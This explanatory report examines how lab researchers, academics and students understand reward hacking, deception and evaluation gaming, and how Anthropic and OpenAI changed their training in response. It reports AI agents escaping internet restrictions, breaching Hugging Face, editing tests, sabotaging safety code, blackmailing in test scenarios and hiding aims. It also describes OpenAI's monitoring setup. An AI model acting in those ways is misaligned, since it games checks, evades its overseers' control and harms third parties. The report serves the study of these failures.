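All the lab participants had thought seriously about these scenarios and said they discussed them regularly at work. One said the company's leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics had often given them little thought. A PhD student said anyone who brings up the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

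This contrast is striking, but the lab group had only seven people. Even if they had been a random sample, their unanimity would be compatible with only about 65% of lab researchers having such discussions.

The two groups' views also overlapped. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one lab researcher expected gradual change and thought people were wrong to imagine a sudden breakthrough. Lab and academic researchers have since written about the subject together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was co-written by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, among others.

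A former lab researcher attributed the divide to experience, saying that people inside the labs remember what models could do two and four years ago, and which arguments for a slowdown turned out to be false. That experience is a good reason to take their forecasts of AI's abilities seriously, but it is less relevant to alignment. Someone who correctly predicted that models would become excellent programmers may still have no idea when those models will start cheating.

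### Selection, money and shared assumptions

Lab staff may also hold different views because of who takes the job. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers already expect AI to transform the world soon. If 30% of them join frontier labs, and 5% of the other 800 do, the labs will employ 60 believers and 40 others. Believers will make up 60% of lab staff but 16% of the remaining researchers, even before anyone at the labs has seen an unreleased model. Interview participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs.

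Researchers could separate selection from learning by questioning the same people before they join a lab and again a year or two later. The four former lab researchers offer a hint, since they once had inside access but no longer have the job. They had mixed views on how clear the path is, but four people are too few to settle the question, and some may have left because they already disagreed with their colleagues.

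Financial interests could distort staff's judgement in either direction. Employees with shares have a reason to believe that the company's models are powerful, and also that they are safe enough to sell. Sceptical interviewees said that answering to investors gives labs an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. Warning that AI might kill everyone is an unusual way to promote a product, but it implies that the product is extremely powerful.

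Coxon's case is therefore unusual. He gave up money by resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before his shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, but his post accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly was unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

Shared assumptions are harder to detect. Participants generally said their colleagues thought as they did. If fifty people at a lab have seen the same internal demonstration and discussed it, their agreement is much weaker evidence than fifty independent opinions. Academics have this problem too. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A lab researcher said academics fear losing funding if they discuss such scenarios. The disagreement between the groups doesn't show which one is biased.

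### A petition with 1,171 names

The largest public expression of concern by lab staff is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. It warns of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Pachocki; and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The number of signatories later grew to more than 1,300, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

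The signatures show that worry about losing control of AI extends beyond outsiders and a few dissidents. But people who sign a petition are not a representative sample. If 10,000 people were eligible to sign, 1,171 names would show only that about 12% supported the statement. Signing was also easier than resigning, particularly for people whose chief executive had signed.

The request is mild enough for people with very different beliefs to support. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that the world is in a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Christian Ryan of Anthropic called American support for the effort vital to the liberties of the free world. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to prevent misuse and misalignment would not keep up. Someone could sign for any of these reasons without being able to explain why a model hacks its reward.

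### Pachocki on alignment and monitoring

Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) is much better evidence of understanding, because it explains how the failures arise. It describes two main ways to train a model to behave well. In the first, developers reward good conduct during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but its success depends on the situations that training covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that Pachocki thought their training should have taught them to respect.

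The second method builds on the good behaviour that a model can learn from its original training text, but later training on very hard goals can undo that behaviour. The model may learn to distort apparently well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

OpenAI has mainly relied on reading models' written reasoning to find out whether these methods worked. The company tried not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, since that can teach models to hide it. Pachocki gives three reasons why this is becoming less reliable:

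- Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which the company often has to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can solve more problems without writing any reasoning at all.

He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. But he also says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

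The essay shows that at least one senior researcher, Pachocki, can explain the failures in detail but has limited ability to predict them. He writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from training, and that large training runs sometimes surprise the people who conduct them.

Outsiders can check some of his claims. The UK AI Security Institute also found that models are becoming harder to monitor, which supports his account of written reasoning. But his expectation that AI will soon drive much of its own development rests partly on what he calls "internal results", which outsiders cannot yet check.

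### Risk estimates and resignations

Coxon's resignation post was mainly about how AI companies respond to the danger. According to Nolan, he wrote that staff at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. His departure is strong evidence that he was worried, but not of a particular safety failure at Anthropic.

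Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that he called this risk "ridiculously high".

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 10% or more, so a 10% estimate isn't unusual in itself. Hubinger's is much more pessimistic because it covers only ten years. His job is to study this danger, so his view may not be typical of the people who train models or build products at the same company.

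Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, claimed more broadly that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He may well be right, and several executives signed the July statement. But Marks was speaking from personal experience, and a safety researcher probably talks most with colleagues who care about safety.

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted frontier labs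 to work with the rigour of nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

The two positions are compatible, since a company can improve its safeguards after every failure and still have larger failures later. Trial and error is a good way to learn when mistakes do little harm, as with simulated cars, but it is much harder to defend when an experimental model can break into another company's systems.

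Some staff resign over issues other than alignment. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI's robotics team in March 2026 because she thought the company had announced an agreement with the Pentagon before sufficiently defining limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A count of "safety resignations" that included hers would be weak evidence of whether staff understand reward hacking.

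### Staff who disagree

In public, lab staff disagree mostly about how serious the danger is and what to do about it. Hubinger shared Coxon's fear of extinction but defended Anthropic's efforts, writing that the company was "trying its best" even though it had no plan yet to align superintelligence. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have been more optimistic. According to Nolan, they have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. But a model that misbehaves half as often can still do more harm if each failure is ten times worse.

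Some staff were unsure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, who had begun to ask himself whether things were moving too fast and was "honestly not sure".

The anonymous interviews contain clearer dissent. One lab researcher opposed fixed limits on automated AI research because the industry might reach a limit and find that it was "not that big of a deal". A ban would then have prevented useful progress without any benefit.

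It is hard to find a named current employee who rejects the warnings outright. This may be because few do, but researchers who think the risks are exaggerated also have little reason to say so publicly, whereas a resignation over extinction risk makes the news. Public statements therefore tend to overstate how worried the average employee is, unless fear of retaliation keeps an even larger number of worried employees quiet.

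### The missing survey

There appears to be no published survey of frontier-lab staff with a stated sampling method. AI Impacts found the same median estimate of extinction risk among academics and industry researchers, but most industry researchers do not work at frontier labs.

Mousicos (2026), in *Study*, reports on a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of "AI workers" had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 40% of respondents gave fear of losing equity or vesting as a reason for staying silent. If frontier-lab staff are similar, their public statements leave out many of their concerns. But the poll was not limited to frontier labs, and the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the 82% in the headline about staying quiet on safety could include people who said nothing about an inflated sales figure.

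*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional walkout by lab researchers, with a survey as one of the stages. A survey with that purpose would probably attract people who already want a pause. A better survey would have a neutral organisation draw names at random from complete staff lists, with separate samples of people who train models, people who evaluate them and people who build products. If 400 randomly chosen people all replied, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, and they would represent typical staff better than 1,171 volunteers can. Companies would have to provide the lists and promise not to punish anyone for answering, and the organisation would have to keep individual answers from employers.

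The survey should ask lab staff what they believed before they joined, how long they have worked at the lab and whether they own shares in it. It should also ask how often they personally read training records or transcripts, since working at a lab doesn't guarantee that they do. Academics should answer the same questions for comparison.

To measure understanding, the survey would need questions with right answers, such as which programs in a set are cheating. Before a training run, staff could also estimate how often the model will exploit its reward, and the company could later score their forecasts without publishing the details. Academics could forecast the same run from a written description. If lab staff did much better, the researchers could give some of the academics the internal records and see whether the gap closed.

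Bodkin and colleagues propose a related test, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and the people responsible for it must explain it without help from AI, showing a deep understanding of its design and of how the code behaves. They would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry understands these well enough, so a team could pass the audit without knowing why its model cheats.

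## Where do practitioners learn about these failures?

Most practitioners never see a frontier lab's training records, so they learn about reward hacking, deceptive behaviour and evaluation gaming from textbooks, courses, colleagues and company reports, or by seeing a model misbehave. Teaching material is public and easy to examine, so it is good evidence of what students had the chance to learn, but much weaker evidence of what they will remember when they write a reward function years later.

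### Three textbooks

The standard textbook on reinforcement learning is Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, whose second edition came out in 2018. Sutton and Barto warn in an early chapter that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might take them and lose the game. Their main discussion of the problem starts on page 469, in the last chapter, where they write that agents can find unexpected ways to obtain reward, some of them undesirable or even dangerous.

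Sutton and Barto also write that engineers usually design rewards by informal trial and error, as most of the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' later survey had done. One common adjustment is to add points for reaching subgoals, but Sutton and Barto warn that the agent may then never reach the real goal. They recommend leaving the reward alone and instead putting the designer's hint into the agent's value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation.

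The advantage is that experience corrects a bad estimate but not a bad reward. In the simplest case, the agent updates its estimate v after each visit to a situation:

$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha\,(\text{observed return} - v)$$

If α is 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the error, so about 10% of the designer's mistake is left after 22 visits. But a mistaken bonus of half a point per step is still worth half a point on the thousandth visit. One participant in Booth's grid experiment had this problem, with a reward that made it worthwhile for the agent to stand at the water and never eat.

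A student who reaches page 470 therefore learns a way to avoid an error that many of Booth's participants made. But the section has no exercise, and a lecturer short of time will probably drop the last chapter first. Michael Hahsler of SMU, a university in Dallas, however, built a lecture called *Reward Engineering* around this section. Brad Knox, who led the review of rewards for self-driving cars, has given a guest lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, on shaping, trial-and-error design and discounting as separate sources of misalignment.

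David Poole and Alan Mackworth's general AI textbook covers reward hacking in 87 words. Its section on *Social Impact* lists the problem as one of five challenges from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. In one example, a delivery robot puts all the mail in the garbage so that none is left undelivered. In another, a robot hides so that nobody can give it new tasks. The examples illustrate the problem well but don't teach a student how to find such a flaw in advance.

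Nathan Lambert, who has trained openly released language models, wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) as an introduction to the methods for readers who know some mathematics. A whole chapter covers reward hacking, under the name "over-optimization", and describes two kinds of evidence for it. In quantitative studies, the training score keeps rising while performance on other measures eventually falls, as in the earlier toy example. The qualitative evidence comes from models that got worse after too much training, for example by refusing harmless requests.

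Lambert's 30-slide *Lecture 9* uses a real failure as an example. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything users told it. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI rolled the update back on 28 April. The training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. He also calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Accuracy measures how well the model predicts human ratings, and those ratings capture only part of what people want.

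| Text | Reward hacking | Deceptive behaviour | Evaluation gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto | A short early warning and parts of the last chapter | Absent | Absent |
| Poole and Mackworth, *Social Impact* | 87 words | Absent | Absent |
| Lambert | A chapter and a lecture | Mainly as sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear | Contamination, in the chapter on evaluation |

The first two books mostly concern agents that don't use language, so they understandably lack material on deception. Someone who learned reinforcement learning from Sutton and Barto and then moved to language models would therefore have to learn about deception and evaluation gaming elsewhere.

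### Ordinary computer science degrees

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many computer science degrees teach AI safety. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with an analysis of the requirements of 66 American AI majors. Every major required a general AI or machine learning course, and more than a third required a course on AI ethics. The paper sorted AI courses into 13 types, including robotics and reinforcement learning, but had no separate type for AI safety, so a required safety course would presumably count as ethics or "miscellaneous".

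Courses that teach ethics are easier to count. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and PD, 2026) searched 955 AI-related syllabuses from top American universities and found ethics content in 83 of them, or 9%. Most of these courses gave it one or two sessions, typically on bias, privacy, transparency and social impact. A similar search of 3,395 syllabuses from leading Indian institutions found ethics content in 2%. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 12% for technical machine learning courses. *Do I Have to Take This Class?*, a review of 250 computer science degrees worldwide, found that almost half of the universities offered no course on computing ethics.

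These figures are a poor guide to how many students hear about reward hacking. An ethics course can cover biased hiring software without mentioning proxy rewards. Hahsler's lecture covers reward design, but it is part of a technical course that a search for ethics content could easily miss. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, describes the data on AI education as "fragmented and lagging".

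Some introductory courses now begin with these failures. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes a course that opened with *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player acts as an AI that makes paperclips. Students then wrote two or three pages connecting the game to ideas such as specification gaming, instrumental convergence and the "treachery turn" (usually "treacherous turn"), in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to. Students could probably explain these ideas afterwards, but they would have had little practice at finding a loophole in a reward.

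### University courses on AI safety

Universities have started to offer courses on AI safety. The University of Massachusetts' *CS 690S* has a lecture on reward hacking, right after the one on reinforcement learning. Stanford's autumn 2025 course covers reward functions in its second week. In Princeton's *COS 598A*, debates about papers count for 35% of the grade. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course in Toronto, had room for 60 students.

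The best documented example is the course that Boaz Barak taught at Harvard in autumn 2025. Barak works at OpenAI, which he disclosed to students as a potential conflict of interest. His syllabus for *CS 2881R* (2025) gave one of 13 sessions to scheming, reward hacking and deception, with guest lecturers from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, two organisations that study these problems. For that week's experiment, students were to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie. Evaluation gaming had no session of its own, but in the *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) Barak said that measurement would play a significant part in the course and asked how to define sandbagging precisely.

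Students had to replicate a version of the emergent misalignment experiment to apply, so everyone admitted had already tried to produce a serious training failure. For the midterm assignment, they reproduced one of five safety papers and added their own variation. They finished with a research paper and a poster.

In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg explains that he wanted assignments that were hard to do and easy to check. Recreating a paper's main figure met both conditions, but a student could also do it by having an AI agent run the original code. Engineers who design rewards face much the same difficulty. A compulsory twist was meant to prevent this shortcut, though Rinberg acknowledges that better AI tools may eventually make it ineffective.

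The course was popular. Rinberg reports that 274 people filled in an interest form, and Harvard's official evaluation (2025) covers 65 students. The 35 who rated the course gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. However, these ratings measure satisfaction, and the evaluation does not test whether students became better at recognising or predicting reward hacking.

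One student complained that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and wanted more time to challenge the speakers. The syllabus offers some support for this, since eight of the ten guest lecturers it names worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Barak had written in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that speakers from OpenAI were easier for him to get. But these guests also gave students rare access to people who had watched frontier models go wrong.

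The students' comments also offer some evidence on Field's suggestion that teaching researchers the main alignment concepts would make them more concerned. One student had "learned not to fear the rapid growth of AI", while another had a stronger desire to work in safety research. Rinberg reports that some students felt better informed but said their overall position had not changed much. A few comments can't settle the question, but they suggest that a semester of teaching doesn't change everyone's views in the same way.

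Many of the students already cared about the subject. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, who took the course, wrote in a blog post that Chooi was already helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group and that Siwek had read a book on alignment over the summer.

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a very different course at a Japanese engineering university. Its 35 students did no programming. They chose a failure, such as a hallucination or a badly specified reward, and planned how to test for it. Of the 19 who answered a survey afterwards, 84% said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety. On each of the three learning questions, two respondents chose "not at all achieved" and nobody chose the next-lowest option, so they may have misread the scale. Students' own estimates of how much they learned are weak evidence, particularly when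 nearly half of the class didn't answer.

### Fellowships and independent courses

Many people learn about AI safety outside a degree. BlueDot runs courses on technical AI safety, governance and strategy, in which small groups work through readings. The amount of practical work depends on the track, according to Tan and colleagues. ARENA, a London-based training programme, is much more technical, and its participants write code for reinforcement learning, interpretability and model evaluation. MATS pairs researchers with experienced mentors. Its summer 2026 programme offered 120 fellows 12 weeks of full-time research, with mentors from organisations including Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

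These programmes usually connect the three failures more closely than the older textbooks do. One introductory reading list starts with an article on specification gaming, moves on to training models from human ratings, and then assigns a study in which models trained this way learned to mislead their raters. Readers can see from this sequence how a flawed reward might produce deception, while Sutton and Barto's textbook discusses flawed rewards but not deception.

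Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), from the Center for AI Safety, covers deception and reward hacking, which it calls "proxy gaming". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used an AI model to write 1,503 questions based on the book's ten chapters. Each question describes a high-stakes situation and asks an AI system to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. There seems to be no comparable test of what human readers learn from the book.

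Programmes mostly report participants' careers instead. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues count at least 15 members of their student group who moved into AI safety roles that year, which they call an outlier. They advise other groups to identify promising people early and invest heavily in them. This is a sensible way to fill safety jobs, but it makes a group's own effect hard to measure. For example, if a programme picks 100 promising people and 75 go into safety work, it can truthfully report a 75% success rate, even if 60 of those 75 would have done so anyway and the programme changed only 15 careers.

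A lottery would solve this problem. Harvard had far more interested people than places, so it could have drawn names at random from those who completed the entry assignment. A year later, researchers could have given a mix of honest and cheating programs to both the people who were drawn and those who weren't, and compared how many of the cheating programs each group found.

### How "reward hacking" became a common term

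Poole and Mackworth's five challenges, which include reward hacking, come from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented safety as a set of ordinary research problems about accidents and suggested experiments for studying them. Its examples were cleaning robots and simple games that could fail without harming anyone, so for several years reward hacking was mostly of academic interest.

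Real examples helped the idea spread. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, began a public list of systems that had satisfied their instructions in unintended ways, and in 2020 DeepMind published an article about it. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over. The list probably appeals to researchers partly because those who dislike philosophical arguments can accept such an example without taking a position on superintelligence. Many of the researchers in Gates and Burns's study had asked for this kind of evidence.

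Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking in 2022. In 2024 Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, published a long review called *Reward Hacking*, which Barak later put on his reading list. By then language models were writing code, and the problem was appearing in commercial products. In February 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet described the model's "excessive focus on passing tests". Three months later, its system card for Claude 4 had a section headed "Reward hacking".

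METR's tests of o3 followed in June. In *AI in 2025*, at the end of the year, Gleave (2025) told a workshop of alignment researchers that engineering teams still frequently encountered agents that hacked their tests, despite significant efforts by AI companies to stop this. Wang and colleagues describe the same shift from a theoretical curiosity to a systemic risk.

The term has since reached ordinary developers. One developer's online glossary has an entry for *Reward Hacking* alongside basic terms such as "tokens" and "fine-tuning", and defines it as "when a model satisfies the metric while missing the point". Its examples include a model that loses points for replies of more than 200 tokens (fragments of words) and so writes 199 with the useful part cut off, and an agent that edits the tests it has to pass. An engineer could learn enough from this entry to look for both problems.

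As the term spread, its meaning became looser than Skalse's definition. Most of the complaints in *Reward Hacking in the Wild*, for example, are about other kinds of misbehaviour. An engineer who learns the term from social media may therefore know that it refers to bad behaviour by agents but not that it involves a score.

"Scalable oversight" was also one of the five problems, but most of the researchers in Field's survey had at most heard of it. This is probably because engineers see reward hacking in their own work but rarely have to supervise a system whose work nobody can check, or at least rarely notice when they do.

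### Did safety research stay within a small community?

Safety research seems to have circulated mostly among people who were already interested. It has its own vocabulary, forums, fellowships and funders. Rinberg encouraged Barak's students to publish their work on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, and they wrote 11 posts there. When Rinberg described the course on the same forum, a grantmaker offered to help fund similar courses at other universities. Gleave's workshop, held just before the machine learning conference NeurIPS, drew just over 300 people and was the largest its organisers had run.

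Publication counts also suggest a small field. Jeans reports an older estimate from Georgetown University in *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety*. A small share of papers can still have a large readership, so this figure doesn't measure how widely the ideas spread.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) examined connections between 6,442 papers from 12 major machine learning and language conferences from 2020 to 2025. It found that work on AI safety and work on AI ethics formed two largely separate networks, with a "homophily" of 83.1%, meaning that about five in six links joined work in the same field.

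How striking this is depends on the relative size of the two groups. If a fraction p of the papers were about safety and links formed at random, the expected share of links within a group would be

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If the two groups were equal in size, chance alone would produce 50%, so 83.1% would indicate strong separation. But if one group had 90% of the papers, chance alone would produce 82%. Roytburg also found few papers that combined the two approaches, which is consistent with a real divide.

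But the study compares safety with ethics, not with the rest of machine learning, so it does not show whether reinforcement learning researchers read work on reward hacking. A direct test would check how many of a random sample of reinforcement learning papers cite work on flawed rewards. Knox and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, and found that self-driving papers rarely discussed the drawbacks of reward shaping, although researchers had known about them for decades. By 2021, then, most of these authors either did not know about the drawbacks or did not think them worth mentioning.

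More recent evidence suggests the opposite, at least for reward hacking. Wang and colleagues, whose survey of reward hacking had 23 contributors, belong to a general language research group at Fudan University. Engineers at Reflection and on the Qwen team dealt with reward hacking because it was damaging their models, and the benchmark builders Li and colleagues interviewed brought up Goodhart's law without prompting. Some of these people may have read alignment research, while others may have encountered the problem first and looked up its name later.

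Citation counts would also miss people who use different terms for the same failures. A study that searched for "reward hacking" could overlook Lambert's chapter on over-optimization, which discusses much of the same material. It seems likely that the idea of reward hacking has reached much of the machine learning field, while arguments about instrumental convergence and long-term risk have reached much less of it.

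### Colleagues, forums and incident reports

Engineers probably learn a lot from colleagues and online reading, but nobody seems to have surveyed them about where they first heard of reward hacking. Different sources teach different things. One course from Lens Academy, which teaches partly through online discussion groups, follows a single book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The academy's founder, quoted in a discussion of *Reflections on Lens Academy*, says the book makes a relatively compelling introductory case for the risk of an AI takeover. Someone who takes this course may be able to explain why an AI would resist shutdown but not know how to hide tests from a coding agent, while a reader of the developer's glossary might have the opposite gap.

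Company disclosures are one of the few ways outsiders can learn about failures inside frontier labs. In October 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. An engineer who reads how OpenAI's agents used an internal system to pass messages to each other can check which shared systems their own agents can write to. Such reports also show how long a problem can go unnoticed.

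Like the public complaints about coding agents, however, a list of cases can't show how common the behaviour is. Suppose one company has 20 serious incidents and publishes 19, while another has 200 and publishes five. A customer who counts the published reports will choose the second company, which had ten times as many incidents. Such comparisons also put more open companies at a disadvantage, so companies may decide to publish less.

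Anthropic's report on its cybersecurity incidents was more informative in this respect, because the company disclosed how many transcripts it had searched and that its first search had missed a case. But readers can't calculate a general rate of misbehaviour from these numbers, because the incidents depended on an unusual configuration error.

Incident reports also tend to describe what an agent did in more detail than why. To learn how to prevent reward hacking, an engineer needs to know what the training rewarded. OpenAI disclosed some of this about its GPT-4o update, whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users often like agreement, so engineers elsewhere can see why that reward might produce flattery and reconsider similar ones. Lambert added the incident to his lecture within a year or so.

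OpenAI's account of the goblins could become a good exercise too. A teacher could give students the reward model and a set of answers, tell them the reward model has an odd preference, and ask them to find it before they see what the trained model does. They would learn to search for a flaw without being told what it is, which none of the three textbooks teaches. But the exercise would require the reward model, and companies rarely release those.

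## Does knowing about these failures change what companies do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed how they train models, partly because of reward hacking. Anthropic adopted a remedy that its researchers had tested. OpenAI made most of its publicly known changes after its own models misbehaved.

### Anthropic's experiment

Betley's team had shown that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat during ordinary reinforcement learning could have the same effect. They told a model about some ways to cheat, using either a prompt or specially written training documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process that were known to be exploitable.

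The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also misbehaved in ways that earned it no reward. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent, so an engineer who tested it only in chats would have missed the problem.

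Three remedies worked: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is permitted. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

The likely explanation is that training strengthens whatever led the model to the rewarded answer. A model that cheats against its instructions is behaving like an untrustworthy character, and it was trained on a great deal of text in which people who cheat at one thing also lie about others. Training may strengthen that whole character. If the prompt permits cheating, the same answer is obedient, so there is no reason for training to make the model generally disobedient. Betley's team had seen a similar effect, where the harm largely disappeared when users in the training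 data asked for insecure code for a security class.

Anthropic said it had begun using inoculation prompting in training Claude, and recommended it as a backstop for hacks that other measures miss. Research clearly led to this change, but that research was a response to a problem in a product. Nine months before the announcement, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet focused too much on passing tests. Inoculation prompting was also unusually easy to adopt, because it only adds a sentence or two to a prompt and causes no delay. Outsiders can't check how widely Anthropic uses it.

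### A similar remedy that failed

Inoculation prompts have to be present during training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether developers could instead protect a model in advance, by teaching it that reward hacking is acceptable before training that rewards hacking. This would help developers who don't control the later training.

Researchers generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on them. They then gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. Afterwards they measured misconduct in several ways, including one test where the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment,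 and another where it could frame a colleague to gain more influence.

The documents seemed to have worked, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the probability that its four runs would be the four highest of the nine is 1/126, or about 0.008. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

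Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override what the model already associated with cheating. When they used documents to link reward hacking to ethical stances that the model didn't already connect with it, the trained model did adopt those stances. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and fairly short training runs.

Someone can explain a failure correctly and still predict it badly. For example, an engineer who had read Anthropic's study might reasonably conclude that a model is safe if it believes hacking is acceptable. They could train that belief into a model, confirm it by asking the model, and end up with something more dangerous than if they had done nothing.

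Inoculation prompting isn't a settled remedy either. Jose and Stastny replicated its benefit but note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. The technique also doesn't stop the cheating, and can make a model learn to cheat sooner.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's changes in 2026 took far more work than adding a sentence to a prompt. By June, the company had learned that models could recognise its tests and that some risky behaviour became more common after release. Digital Today reports that OpenAI responded with Deployment Simulation, a test that imitates real use as closely as possible. The simulation predicted most risks well. Only one prediction was wrong by a factor of ten or more, and it was for "Calculator Hacking", a form of reward hacking in GPT-5.4.

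In July, OpenAI described misconduct by a model in internal use that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations and monitoring. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be low in severity.

The breach of Hugging Face the same month led to much larger changes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the company's slowdown to the breach and to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

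Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal use it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It now required monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of its stronger models. Detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If a serious alert reaches staff and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also said it was improving its reward models and training its models not to exploit graders.

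These measures didn't prevent another failure. On 20 September, an agent in training got around the restrictions that were supposed to keep it off the internet. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that the agent suspected its task came from BrowseComp, the benchmark whose answers Claude Opus 4.6 had decrypted, and searched a copy of the benchmark for the answer. OpenAI already had a safety case for the run, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run was safe enough to continue. In it, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

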